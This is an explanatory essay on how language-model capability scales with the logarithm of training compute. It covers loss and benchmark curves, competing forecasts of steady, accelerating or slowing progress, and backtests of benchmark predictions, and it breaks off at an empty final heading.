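# Language-model progress and the logarithm of compute: how steady the trend is and what it implies for the near term

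## What it means for progress to follow a trend in log compute

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train one by adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until those probabilities match a large body of writing. The finished model can answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks. Since 2020, researchers have found that these models improve in a fairly regular way as developers use more computation for training. Test scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time the computation grows by a fixed factor, and forecasters extrapolate from that pattern. They disagree about whether progress is now steady, faster than before, or about to slow. Some of that disagreement concerns charts that look alike but plot different quantities.

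### Training compute and the logarithmic axis

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimate of about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. A token is a word or a fragment of one. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), so by this estimate its training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

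The models researchers compare differ enormously in compute. The trends in Kaplan and colleagues' work span eight orders of magnitude, a factor of 100 million. On an ordinary axis, all but the largest models would be crowded together near zero. A logarithmic axis spreads them out because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The base-ten logarithm of 10^23 is 23 and that of 10^24 is 24, so a tenfold increase in compute is always one step to the right, and a fivefold increase is always about 0.7 of a step.

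A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis means that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. The gain from each added FLOP therefore falls steeply as compute grows. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP takes ten times as much additional compute as going from 10^23 to 10^24, for the same gain.

People use the phrase "scaling trend" for three different curves. The loss curve shows a model's error in predicting text falling as its training compute increases. The score curve is S-shaped and plots results on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) against the logarithm of compute. The calendar curve plots the best capability that any model has reached (the frontier) against the date. A forecast for next year has to extend the calendar curve, because it is the only one of the three that includes time.

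### Loss against compute

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token in a held-out text, one takes the probability that the model assigned to the token that really came next, takes the logarithm, reverses the sign, and averages over the text. Lower is better. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% on the right token. The relation to compute C is a power law with a constant:

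L = E + A/C^a

E is the part no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. A/C^a is the reducible part, which shrinks as compute grows.

The formula took about two years to settle. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law with no constant term: loss fell in proportion to C^−0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 11%. They saw no flattening at the largest scales, though they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added the constant when they extended the work to images, video and mathematics, but could not yet estimate it for language. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models and split the reducible part of the loss into one term that shrinks with the number of parameters N and another that shrinks with the number of training tokens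 D, giving L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. If a developer picks the best N and D for each amount of compute, both terms shrink as the same power of compute, so the simpler formula still holds, with new constants. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times more text, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it could be. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, later disputed Hoffmann and colleagues' confidence intervals.

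The power law predicts loss well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after GPT-4's training run began, accurately forecast its final loss. But loss falls slowly as compute grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, on the Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%.

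A forecast of loss doesn't tell us how many tasks a model can do, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in a correct solution are easy to predict. One wrong digit can fail the task while barely changing the average. The way benchmarks score answers also weakens the correlation with compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five families of models. On a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other listed options, the share of questions with such a strong correlation fell to 40%, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.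 More compute reliably raises the probability of the right answer, but it can also raise the probability of a plausible wrong one, and a question counts as solved only when the right answer is the most probable option. The models were small by current standards, and averages over many questions are smoother than results on single questions.

Pass marks add a further distortion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, explains how smooth improvement in an underlying score looks like a sudden jump when a benchmark reports only whether the score clears a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers evidence that scoring is not the only cause. On two broad multiple-choice exams, performance began to improve only after the loss had dropped below a certain level, and this tipping point remained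 when continuous marks replaced right-or-wrong ones. The two accounts differ on the cause, but under both, equal falls in loss lead to very unequal numbers of newly solved tasks.

For the same reason, a flattening loss curve is a poor guide to a model's progress on useful tasks. In Henighan and colleagues' image experiments, much of the useful improvement came with the last small reductions in loss. Image classification after fine-tuning kept improving even as the models' loss neared its irreducible level.

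### Benchmark score against log compute

A benchmark score cannot rise for ever, and researchers usually describe its path with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−slope × (log C − midpoint)))

The floor is the score a model would get by guessing, such as 25% on a four-option test. The ceiling is the best attainable score, which can be below 100% because some benchmarks contain errors, as Ho, Denain and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The midpoint is the logarithm of the compute at which the score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises there. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a variant in which accuracy stays at the floor until an emergence point, then rises along an S-curve.

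To illustrate the shape, suppose a benchmark has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint of 10^24 FLOP, and a slope of 1 per order of magnitude.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 28.3% | |
| 10^22 | 33.3% | 5.0 points |
| 10^23 | 43.8% | 10.5 points |
| 10^24 | 60.0% | 16.2 points |
| 10^25 | 76.2% | 16.2 points |
| 10^26 | 86.7% | 10.5 points |
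| 10^27 | 91.7% | 5.0 points |

Between 10^23 and 10^25 the curve is almost straight. A straight line drawn through those two points stays within about half a percentage point of the curve between them, which is less than the noise in most benchmark results. Extended to 10^27, however, the line gives a score of 108%. Someone with data only from the middle range cannot tell whether scores follow the curve or the line. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a real case from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. A sigmoid and a straight line in log compute both fitted the observed range well and diverged only outside it.

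Using the logarithm has some justification beyond convenience. Fogelson and colleagues, extending earlier work by Schaeffer, imagine a task that requires T correct tokens in a row. If the reducible loss per token is L, the chance of getting one token right is e^(−L), and the chance of getting them all right is e^(−LT). When T is 100, a model that is 90% reliable per token almost never completes the task. At 99% reliability it succeeds 37% of the time, at 99.9% about 90%, and at 99.99% about 99%. Each of these steps cuts the error per token tenfold, and because loss is a power law in compute, each requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Accuracy plotted against log compute therefore stays near zero, climbs steeply and levels off.

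The derivation simplifies real tasks by treating tokens as independent and allowing only one correct wording, but very similar formulas fit real results. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that scores on two common multiple-choice tests curved upwards at low compute and flattened at high compute, and fitted them by modelling the negative logarithm of accuracy as a power law in compute. OpenAI had already used nearly the same form to predict GPT-4's results on most of a set of short programming problems.

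Near the top of the S-curve, the score hardly moves, but the error rate may keep halving at regular intervals of log compute. A model that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its errors, and with the Chinchilla exponent that takes the same 90-fold increase in compute as going from 96% to 98%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its maximum. Saturation therefore reflects the benchmark's limited range and does not show that the models have stopped improving.

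### Frontier capability against calendar time

Forecasters need a scale without a ceiling to follow progress after single benchmarks saturate, and two such scales recur in the debate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need.

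On scales of the first kind, capability tends to be a straight line in log compute so long as the training recipe stays the same. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, extracted a general capability measure from the benchmark results of 77 models. Within each family of models with a common recipe, the logarithm of compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in it. Between families the lines differed, since some developers turned the same compute into more capability than others. Ho and colleagues write the relation in a form that separates the two influences:

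capability = k·ln(compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the gain from each unit of ln(compute), and b represents improvements in algorithms and data. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice, illustrates a rise in b. It used the same compute as Gopher but was smaller and trained on more text, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

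The calendar curve follows from this equation by asking how much each part changes in a year. If k stays fixed,

yearly pace = k × (yearly growth of ln compute) + (yearly growth of b)

The fit against compute estimates only k. How fast developers add compute depends on budgets, chips and electricity, and how fast b grows depends on research. Capability could therefore improve at almost any yearly pace even if its relation to compute stayed perfectly stable.

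Suppose that, with methods held constant, every tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points on an invented capability scale. The coefficient k on the natural logarithm of compute is then 6/2.3, or about 2.6. If compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, capability rises by 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points a year. If compute grows only 2.24-fold a year, or 0.35 orders of magnitude, capability rises half as fast, by 2.1 points a year. Every new model still falls exactly on the same line when capability is plotted against compute, so that chart alone would not show the slowdown.

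Better methods can offset the slowdown. Suppose that compute growth in the invented case drops to 2.24-fold a year and, in the same year, b begins to rise by 2.1 points annually. The pace is still 4.2 points a year, and the calendar curve shows no bend. The 2.1 points from methods equal the gain from multiplying compute by 2.24, so researchers often express such gains as growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. Effective compute in this example still grows fivefold a year.

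With the same numbers, estimating k from frontier models of different years gives too high a value. Those models gain 4.2 points for each 0.35 orders of magnitude of compute, an apparent 12 points per tenfold increase. This is twice the true figure because it includes gains from better methods. Ho and colleagues avoid this error by estimating k only within families of models that share a recipe.

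In practice, b also includes anything that raises the score without raising the compute count, such as the extra computation that some models spend on reasoning before they answer. And k may not be fixed, since some new methods may help large models more than small ones. The yearly pace would then have another term, ln(compute) × (yearly growth of k), and an efficiency gain measured on small models would understate the gain at the frontier. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility, but they had too little data to test it in detail and kept k constant.

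## Three answers: steady, speeding up, or about to slow

The equation for the yearly pace allows three forecasts. Capability will keep rising at its present pace if compute keeps growing and methods keep improving at their current rates. It will rise faster if methods start to improve faster, and more slowly if developers can't keep multiplying their compute as quickly as they have. Most defenders of these forecasts accept that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. They disagree about how fast compute will grow and methods will improve, and about what the gains are worth.

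### Steady: a constant pace from exponential spending

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the steady view in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute (the compute a model uses while answering). He added that developers can apparently spend any amount of money and get continuous and predictable gains.

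This relation gives steady yearly progress only if resources grow by the same factor every year. The logarithmic return then cancels out the exponential growth in resources, so progress plotted against time is a straight line.

Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future, because he thinks the economic and social value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially" as intelligence rises in equal steps. Merely exponential growth in value might not be enough to justify the spending. If intelligence I is the natural logarithm of resources R, each extra unit of I requires about 2.7 times the resources. If value grows exponentially with I, it is some power of the resources, R^c. With c at 0.5, spending 100 times as much brings only 10 times the value, and the investment eventually stops paying. With c at 1.5, the same increase in spending brings 1,000 times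 the value. A super-exponential curve eventually outgrows R^c for every c, so if Altman is right, value must at some point exceed cost.

He doesn't measure this, but his example suggests why value might behave that way. He imagines a thousand or a million copies of a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. Slightly less capable agents might be worth little in any number, so a small gain in ability could produce a very large gain in value. A more cautious valuation would count only the wages a model saves on each task. A task twice as long would then be worth twice as much, so doubling the length of task a model can handle would be worthwhile only if it took less than double the resources.

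Altman's remaining observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He points to a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is faster than tenfold a year, though it compares two different models rather than a fixed level of ability. Cheap use matters to the steady view because it can bring in revenue to pay for the next, larger training run.

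The steady forecast therefore requires that capability keep following the logarithm of resources and that the returns keep resources growing by a constant factor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the first premise with a record that spans six orders of magnitude of model size, but it also describes scaling laws as empirical regularities that may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience. Its evidence on the second premise includes a less encouraging case, in which OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted. In that case, the gain in capability was not valuable enough to justify the cost of keeping the model in service, or at least not valuable enough to beat the alternatives.

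The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam defends a steady pace on different grounds in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), published in September on the economics writer Noah Smith's blog. Naam grants that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress that is extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he argues that the level of capability rose while the rate of progress did not keep climbing. A one-off jump puts all later models above the old trend without making later yearly gains any larger, whereas a rate that keeps climbing makes each year's gain bigger than the last.

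Naam sorts AI self-improvement into five types. Type 1 makes human researchers more productive. Types 2 to 4 involve growing autonomy, but each improvement is still harder to get than the last. Only Type 5, in which returns increase, is a runaway process. He sees real progress on the first two, since AI helps research staff and strong models can train and improve smaller ones. He sees no clear evidence yet of Type 3, apart from some recent claims by Alibaba, and none of Type 4. He expects autonomous self-improvement to come but doubts it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

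His main evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research work. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's figure was close to the average for the period. Naam contrasts this with a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that METR's time horizon doubles with every five-point increase in the ECI. By that rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4 and 11 hours, which are 16 and 44 times as long.

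Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks are not alike. The comparison is also better evidence about autonomy than about speed. A researcher who has to correct a model every 15 minutes may still finish a project much sooner than one working without a model, and the argument for acceleration depends on the size of that speedup.

### Speeding up: AI that improves the methods

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes that argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She wrote it in November in response to a METR report on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. She did not work on the report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thinks AI is probably responsible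 for most of the acceleration, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version of the report. Cotra asks what must be true inside Anthropic if AI really has doubled the pace.

She measures overall capability by effective compute, and uses Anthropic's term "compute multipliers" for the part that comes from better methods. Let c be the yearly growth in the logarithm of training compute, and m the yearly growth in the logarithm of the multipliers. The ordinary pace is c + m. If AI makes the multipliers grow x times as fast and compute grows as before, the overall pace doubles when

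c + x·m = 2(c + m), which gives x = 2 + c/m

All the extra progress has to come from methods, so their pace must more than double. If compute and methods normally contribute equally, x is 3, and if methods normally contribute twice as much as compute, it is 2.5. Cotra estimates x at about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

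Her next step goes from methods to the labour that produces them. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour alone runs into a limit. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

pace of discovery ∝ labour^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of roughly 4 to 9. Repeating the calculation with other exponents for labour shows that this range is very sensitive to the assumption of equal weights.

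| Speed-up in methods | Labour needed, exponent 0.3 | Labour needed, exponent 0.5 (Cotra) | Labour needed, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 4x | 2.7x |
| 3x | 39x | 9x | 4.8x |

Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Each new compute multiplier takes more work than the last, and in the past AI companies kept up by hiring more people and buying more compute. When discovery speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift may have reached about 10x. She calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from internal models. Their reports support her estimate only modestly, because people are poor judges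 of how long their work would have taken without help, and METR found such reports hard to interpret.

Cotra's tenfold uplift means that a researcher does everything ten times faster, as if living in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. She means more than giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way and some work has to happen in sequence. Anthropic probably could not have achieved a speed-up of this size by hiring, however many people it took on.

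The final step is a feedback loop in which better models speed researchers up further, and faster research brings better models sooner. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Whether it compounds that fast depends on how much more capable models must become to raise the pace again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress now runs at twice the old pace, and that the pace doubles again each time models gain as much as they used to gain in two years. The first such gain takes 12 months, the next six, and the next three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Now suppose instead that each further doubling of the pace takes twice as much capability as the one before. Then every doubling takes 12 months, so progress keeps accelerating but the doublings don't get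 closer together. If the requirement more than doubles each time, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Naam calculates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. A simple model, not Naam's own, can illustrate the effect of such a shortfall. Suppose each unit of progress from people and added compute leads to r further units through AI's help with research, each of those leads to r more, and so on. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. The loop sustains itself only when r reaches 1. If it is 5 to 10 times too weak, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI's help raises the pace of progress by only 11 to 25%.

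That would be hard to reconcile with a doubling. But Naam wrote in September, before METR's report came out, and said that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that the field needed better data. In the same simple model, a doubling caused entirely by AI implies an r of about 0.5. That is much higher than a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would suggest, but only half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. So METR's figure, taken at face value, is evidence against the lower end of what Naam thought plausible, but it doesn't establish Cotra's extrapolation, which also requires r to rise as AI takes over more of the research, and to rise faster than good ideas run out.

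Cotra's argument is consistent with the logarithmic law. If she is right, the curve of capability over time bends upwards, and new models land above the old line on the chart of capability against training compute.

### About to slow: a rising bill for each equal gain

The philosopher Toby Ord saw steeply diminishing returns in the gains that Altman found predictable. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model (a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers). The chart shows accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in straight lines as compute increases, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so equal gains in accuracy take exponentially more compute. Ord points out that computer scientists usually take that pattern as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least by the method in use. Brute-force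 search, which tries every possible solution, shows the same pattern.

Ord makes the same point with OpenAI's successive models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so each used around 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. Users could easily see the improvement each time, but Ord remarks that in any other walk of life people would expect to notice a difference after a 70-fold increase in resources. Two more steps of the same size would take about 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP.

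Ord derives his most striking figure from Kaplan and colleagues' finding that loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is compute. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. Ord told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that developers had in fact achieved one such halving, that a second would take another million times as much compute, and that by the third it would probably be "game over".

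The factor of a million overstates the problem. It comes from a formula without a constant term, so the error it measures includes the part of the loss that no model can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues' later curve bends away from a power law, much of which is expected as total loss approaches its irreducible level, though Ord takes the bend to mean that scaling is even worse than the earlier work implied. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, halving the reducible part takes about 90 times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, it will increase 90-fold in a little over three years and a million-fold in ten.

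The correction changes how much each gain costs, but each equal gain still costs a constant multiple of the last. A company that spends $500 million on a training run and wants three more tenfold steps will have to spend $500 billion on the last one, unless compute gets cheaper. At some point the next step will be larger than any company can fund, build or power. The argument for a slowdown needs only one more premise, that this point is near.

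Ord argues that better algorithms don't change how performance scales with compute. He cites estimates from Epoch AI that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together they make effective compute grow about 12-fold a year, with roughly 40% of the gain coming from algorithms. In his view, the algorithms reduce the compute needed for every result by the same factor, so further progress still takes exponentially more compute.

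He is right about the curve, but the distinction matters less for a forecast by date than he implies, because a threefold gain in efficiency adds as much to effective compute as a threefold increase in hardware. On Epoch's figures, if training compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, effective compute would grow sixfold instead of 12-fold, and the yearly gain in capability would fall by about 28%. If training compute stopped growing, capability would still improve at about 44% of the current pace, provided that researchers could keep finding efficiency improvements at the same rate without ever larger runs to test them on.

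The computer scientist Sara Hooker reaches a similar forecast for scaling with a different argument. Her 2024 essay on rules that single out AI models by their training compute, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models and found that such cases were part of a systematic trend, according to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* by the investor Philipp Dubach.

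Hooker attributes much of recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning models to follow instructions, training them on people's preferences, using large models to teach small ones, and having models reason step by step or look up documents before they answer. She thinks scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Abilities on particular tasks often follow irregular curves, which researchers fit to too few models. She expects future gains to come from inference compute, synthetic data that developers can shape to their needs, and better interfaces between people and AI.

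Hooker's comparisons are better evidence about size than about compute. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a small model trained on enough text can use as much compute as a large one. Llama-3 8B would match Falcon 180B's training compute if its developers had trained it on 22.5 times as many tokens as Falcon. The comparisons also set newer models against older ones, and a rise in b would produce the same pattern. They show that developers have learned to get better results from smaller models. If that learning continues, scaling could die slowly, in the words of her title, while overall progress stayed fast.

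The Stanford AI100 report of November 2026 contains the same combination. AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. According to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years, but finds that scaling is running into shortages of data and compute, and that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and inference compute. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel thinks new high-quality data are running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

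Constantin's headline is stronger than the panel's conclusions. The panel predicts trouble for one source of progress but leaves open whether others will replace it. Its last conclusion is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the past five. Hooker is one of the panel's 12 members, so its judgement is not fully independent of hers.

Others think the pause in scaling was temporary. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than the model before it, and the newsletter Transformer discussed why. One explanation was that even the richest companies need time to build data centres. Another was that researchers had found cheaper ways to turn compute into performance, which made a larger pre-training run a poor use of money for a while. At the time, Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the old trend. On this view, pre-training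 compute fell because other ways of improving models had become cheaper, not because larger runs had stopped working.

### How Altman and Ord read the same line

Altman and Ord published within four weeks of each other, in January and February 2025, and they describe the same relation. In Altman's form, capability is the logarithm of resources. Solved for resources, the equation gives Ord's form, in which resources are an exponential function of capability:

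I = k × ln R, or equally R = e^(I/k)

Altman and Ord both accept that the relation has been smooth over many orders of magnitude. Altman sees this as a reason to invest, because a company that multiplies its spending can know roughly what it will get. Ord calls the same scaling laws a proof of "poor but predictable scaling". He is measuring progress per dollar, which is probably falling.

Ord comes close to Altman's view when he explains why the scaling laws impressed AI companies so much. When the laws first appeared, AI experiments were cheap by the standards of large companies, which could afford to spend a thousand times more. The possible benefit was vast, perhaps the replacement of more than half of all human labour. He adds that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. If they grow more than in proportion to the resources, each further investment returns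 more than the last, and a few companies will each invest as much as they can. This is the case where c is above 1 in the earlier formula, and it is essentially Altman's third observation. Ord even allows that scaling might produce AI systems that can improve themselves, which could lead to the outcome Cotra forecasts.

The remaining disagreement between them is mostly an empirical question about money. The AI100 panel recently found that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, while the economic effect of AI does not yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. In its words, "AI is not yet paying its way". This weakens the claim that value is already outpacing cost, though it can't refute a claim about future models. The panel's concern about data is a separate problem for Altman. He counts data among the resources whose logarithm sets a model's intelligence,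 and if good text is running out, a larger budget can't simply buy more of it.

### Where the three views part

For the next six to eighteen months, the steady view and the expectation of a slowdown differ mainly over timing. Both imply that equal gains need ever larger budgets. Neither the logarithm nor Ord's 20th power determines in which year budgets will stop growing, because that depends on investors, chips, electricity and construction. A forecaster who expects a slowdown within those months has to show that one of these limits is close, because equal gains required equally steep increases in spending when progress was fast.

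If methods account for a large share of progress, a limit on compute would slow it less. Doubling the overall pace would also be easier, because methods would need a smaller speed-up. With Epoch's figures of fourfold growth in compute and threefold savings from algorithms, x in Cotra's first step is about 3.3, slightly above her range, and the labour required is nearly 11x, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If methods contribute only a quarter of progress, they would need to improve five times as fast to double the overall pace, which takes 25 times the labour under her formula.

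Naam and Cotra disagree about how the returns to research change as AI takes on more of it. Staff surveys and records of unaided success are only indirect evidence on this. A more direct test is whether the pace of progress keeps rising after its first increase or settles at a new level. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone are consistent with a view close to Naam's, with one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

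All of these comparisons assume that the measuring scale has even steps. "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if a point gained by the best models of 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024. Cotra's first step also requires the scale to be linear in the logarithm of effective compute. An older question is whether compute predicts performance on actual tasks well enough to base any of these extrapolations on it, and Hooker disagrees with both Altman and Ord about this.

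## How well benchmark scores can be predicted from training compute

Hooker trusts scaling laws to forecast pre-training loss but not performance on particular tasks. Researchers can check this with a backtest, by setting aside the results of larger or newer models, forecasting them from the remaining data, and measuring the error. In the best-known backtest, forecasts of average scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by about 6 percentage points. Forecasts for single tasks range from nearly exact to more than 10 points off, and some tasks show no trend to extend. Almost all of this evidence comes from models much smaller than today's best.

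### Two routes from compute to a score

In a direct fit, the forecaster plots scores against the logarithm of compute, draws a curve through them (often the sigmoid described earlier), and reads the forecast off the curve. In a two-step fit, the forecaster first predicts the larger model's loss from its compute and then converts that loss into a score:

direct: score = f(log C)

two-step: loss = g(C), then score = h(loss)

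Predicting loss first is useful partly because loss follows a dependable power law. Models with the same loss also tend to have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture, as long as they trained on the same data, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Researchers can therefore estimate h from many sources, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

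The drawback of predicting loss first and then converting it to a score with a function h is that the errors in both steps add up. If the loss forecast is off by a small amount δ, the score forecast is off by roughly δ times the slope of h, plus any error in h itself. A given error in loss therefore shifts the score forecast most where the score rises fastest as loss falls.

### A ladder of small models

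Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, applied the two-step method to two models from the Allen Institute for AI. One had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The procedure went as follows:

1. Train a "ladder" of small models with the same architecture and mix of data as the target. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on one, two, five and ten times the Chinchilla recommendation of 20 tokens per parameter.
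2. Measure each model's task loss, meaning its loss on the text of a benchmark's correct answers. Fit Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss in terms of parameters and tokens, with separate constants for each benchmark.
3. Fit a sigmoid that converts task loss into accuracy. Unfinished models are useful here, and about 1,400 checkpoints supplied the data.
4. Put the target's parameters and tokens into the formula from step 2, and put the resulting loss into the sigmoid from step 3.

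The whole ladder used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. Its largest run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the forecasts reached to roughly 80 times that amount for the smaller target and 200 times for the larger one. These were the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 51.3% | 51.6% | 0.3 |
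| PIQA (physical common sense) | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 59.9% | 61.6% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a story continues) | 85.3% | 83.2% | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.9% | 48.6% | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.2% | 87.2% | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.7% | 63.8% | 11.1 |

The average error was 4.2 points for the larger target model and 3.8 for the smaller one. On the two ARC tests, both steps made the accuracy forecast too low, because the predicted loss was too high and the sigmoid gave too low an accuracy for any given loss. Most of the error on ARC-Challenge came from the loss forecast. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the full two-step forecast was 17.5% too low in relative terms, and it would have been 5.5% too low if it had used the model's true loss.

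These averages also leave out the tasks that were hardest to predict. Bhagia and colleagues dropped BoolQ and WinoGrande from their test suite because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise steadily, which left both tasks without a forecast.

Meta had used a similar method for Llama 3, and it worked much better on ARC-Challenge. Meta first related the loss on correct answers to compute in models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP. It then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models to the data. The forecast for the largest Llama 3 model was only slightly too low, even though that model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest run in the first step. The Llama 2 models had used more compute than the small runs and may have improved the sigmoid, but they don't explain why the loss forecast succeeded, and that step was where Bhagia and colleagues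 made most of their error. Meta showed this check for only one benchmark. Since a similar method gave such different results on the same test, the distance of an extrapolation is a poor guide to its error.

### Fitting the score directly

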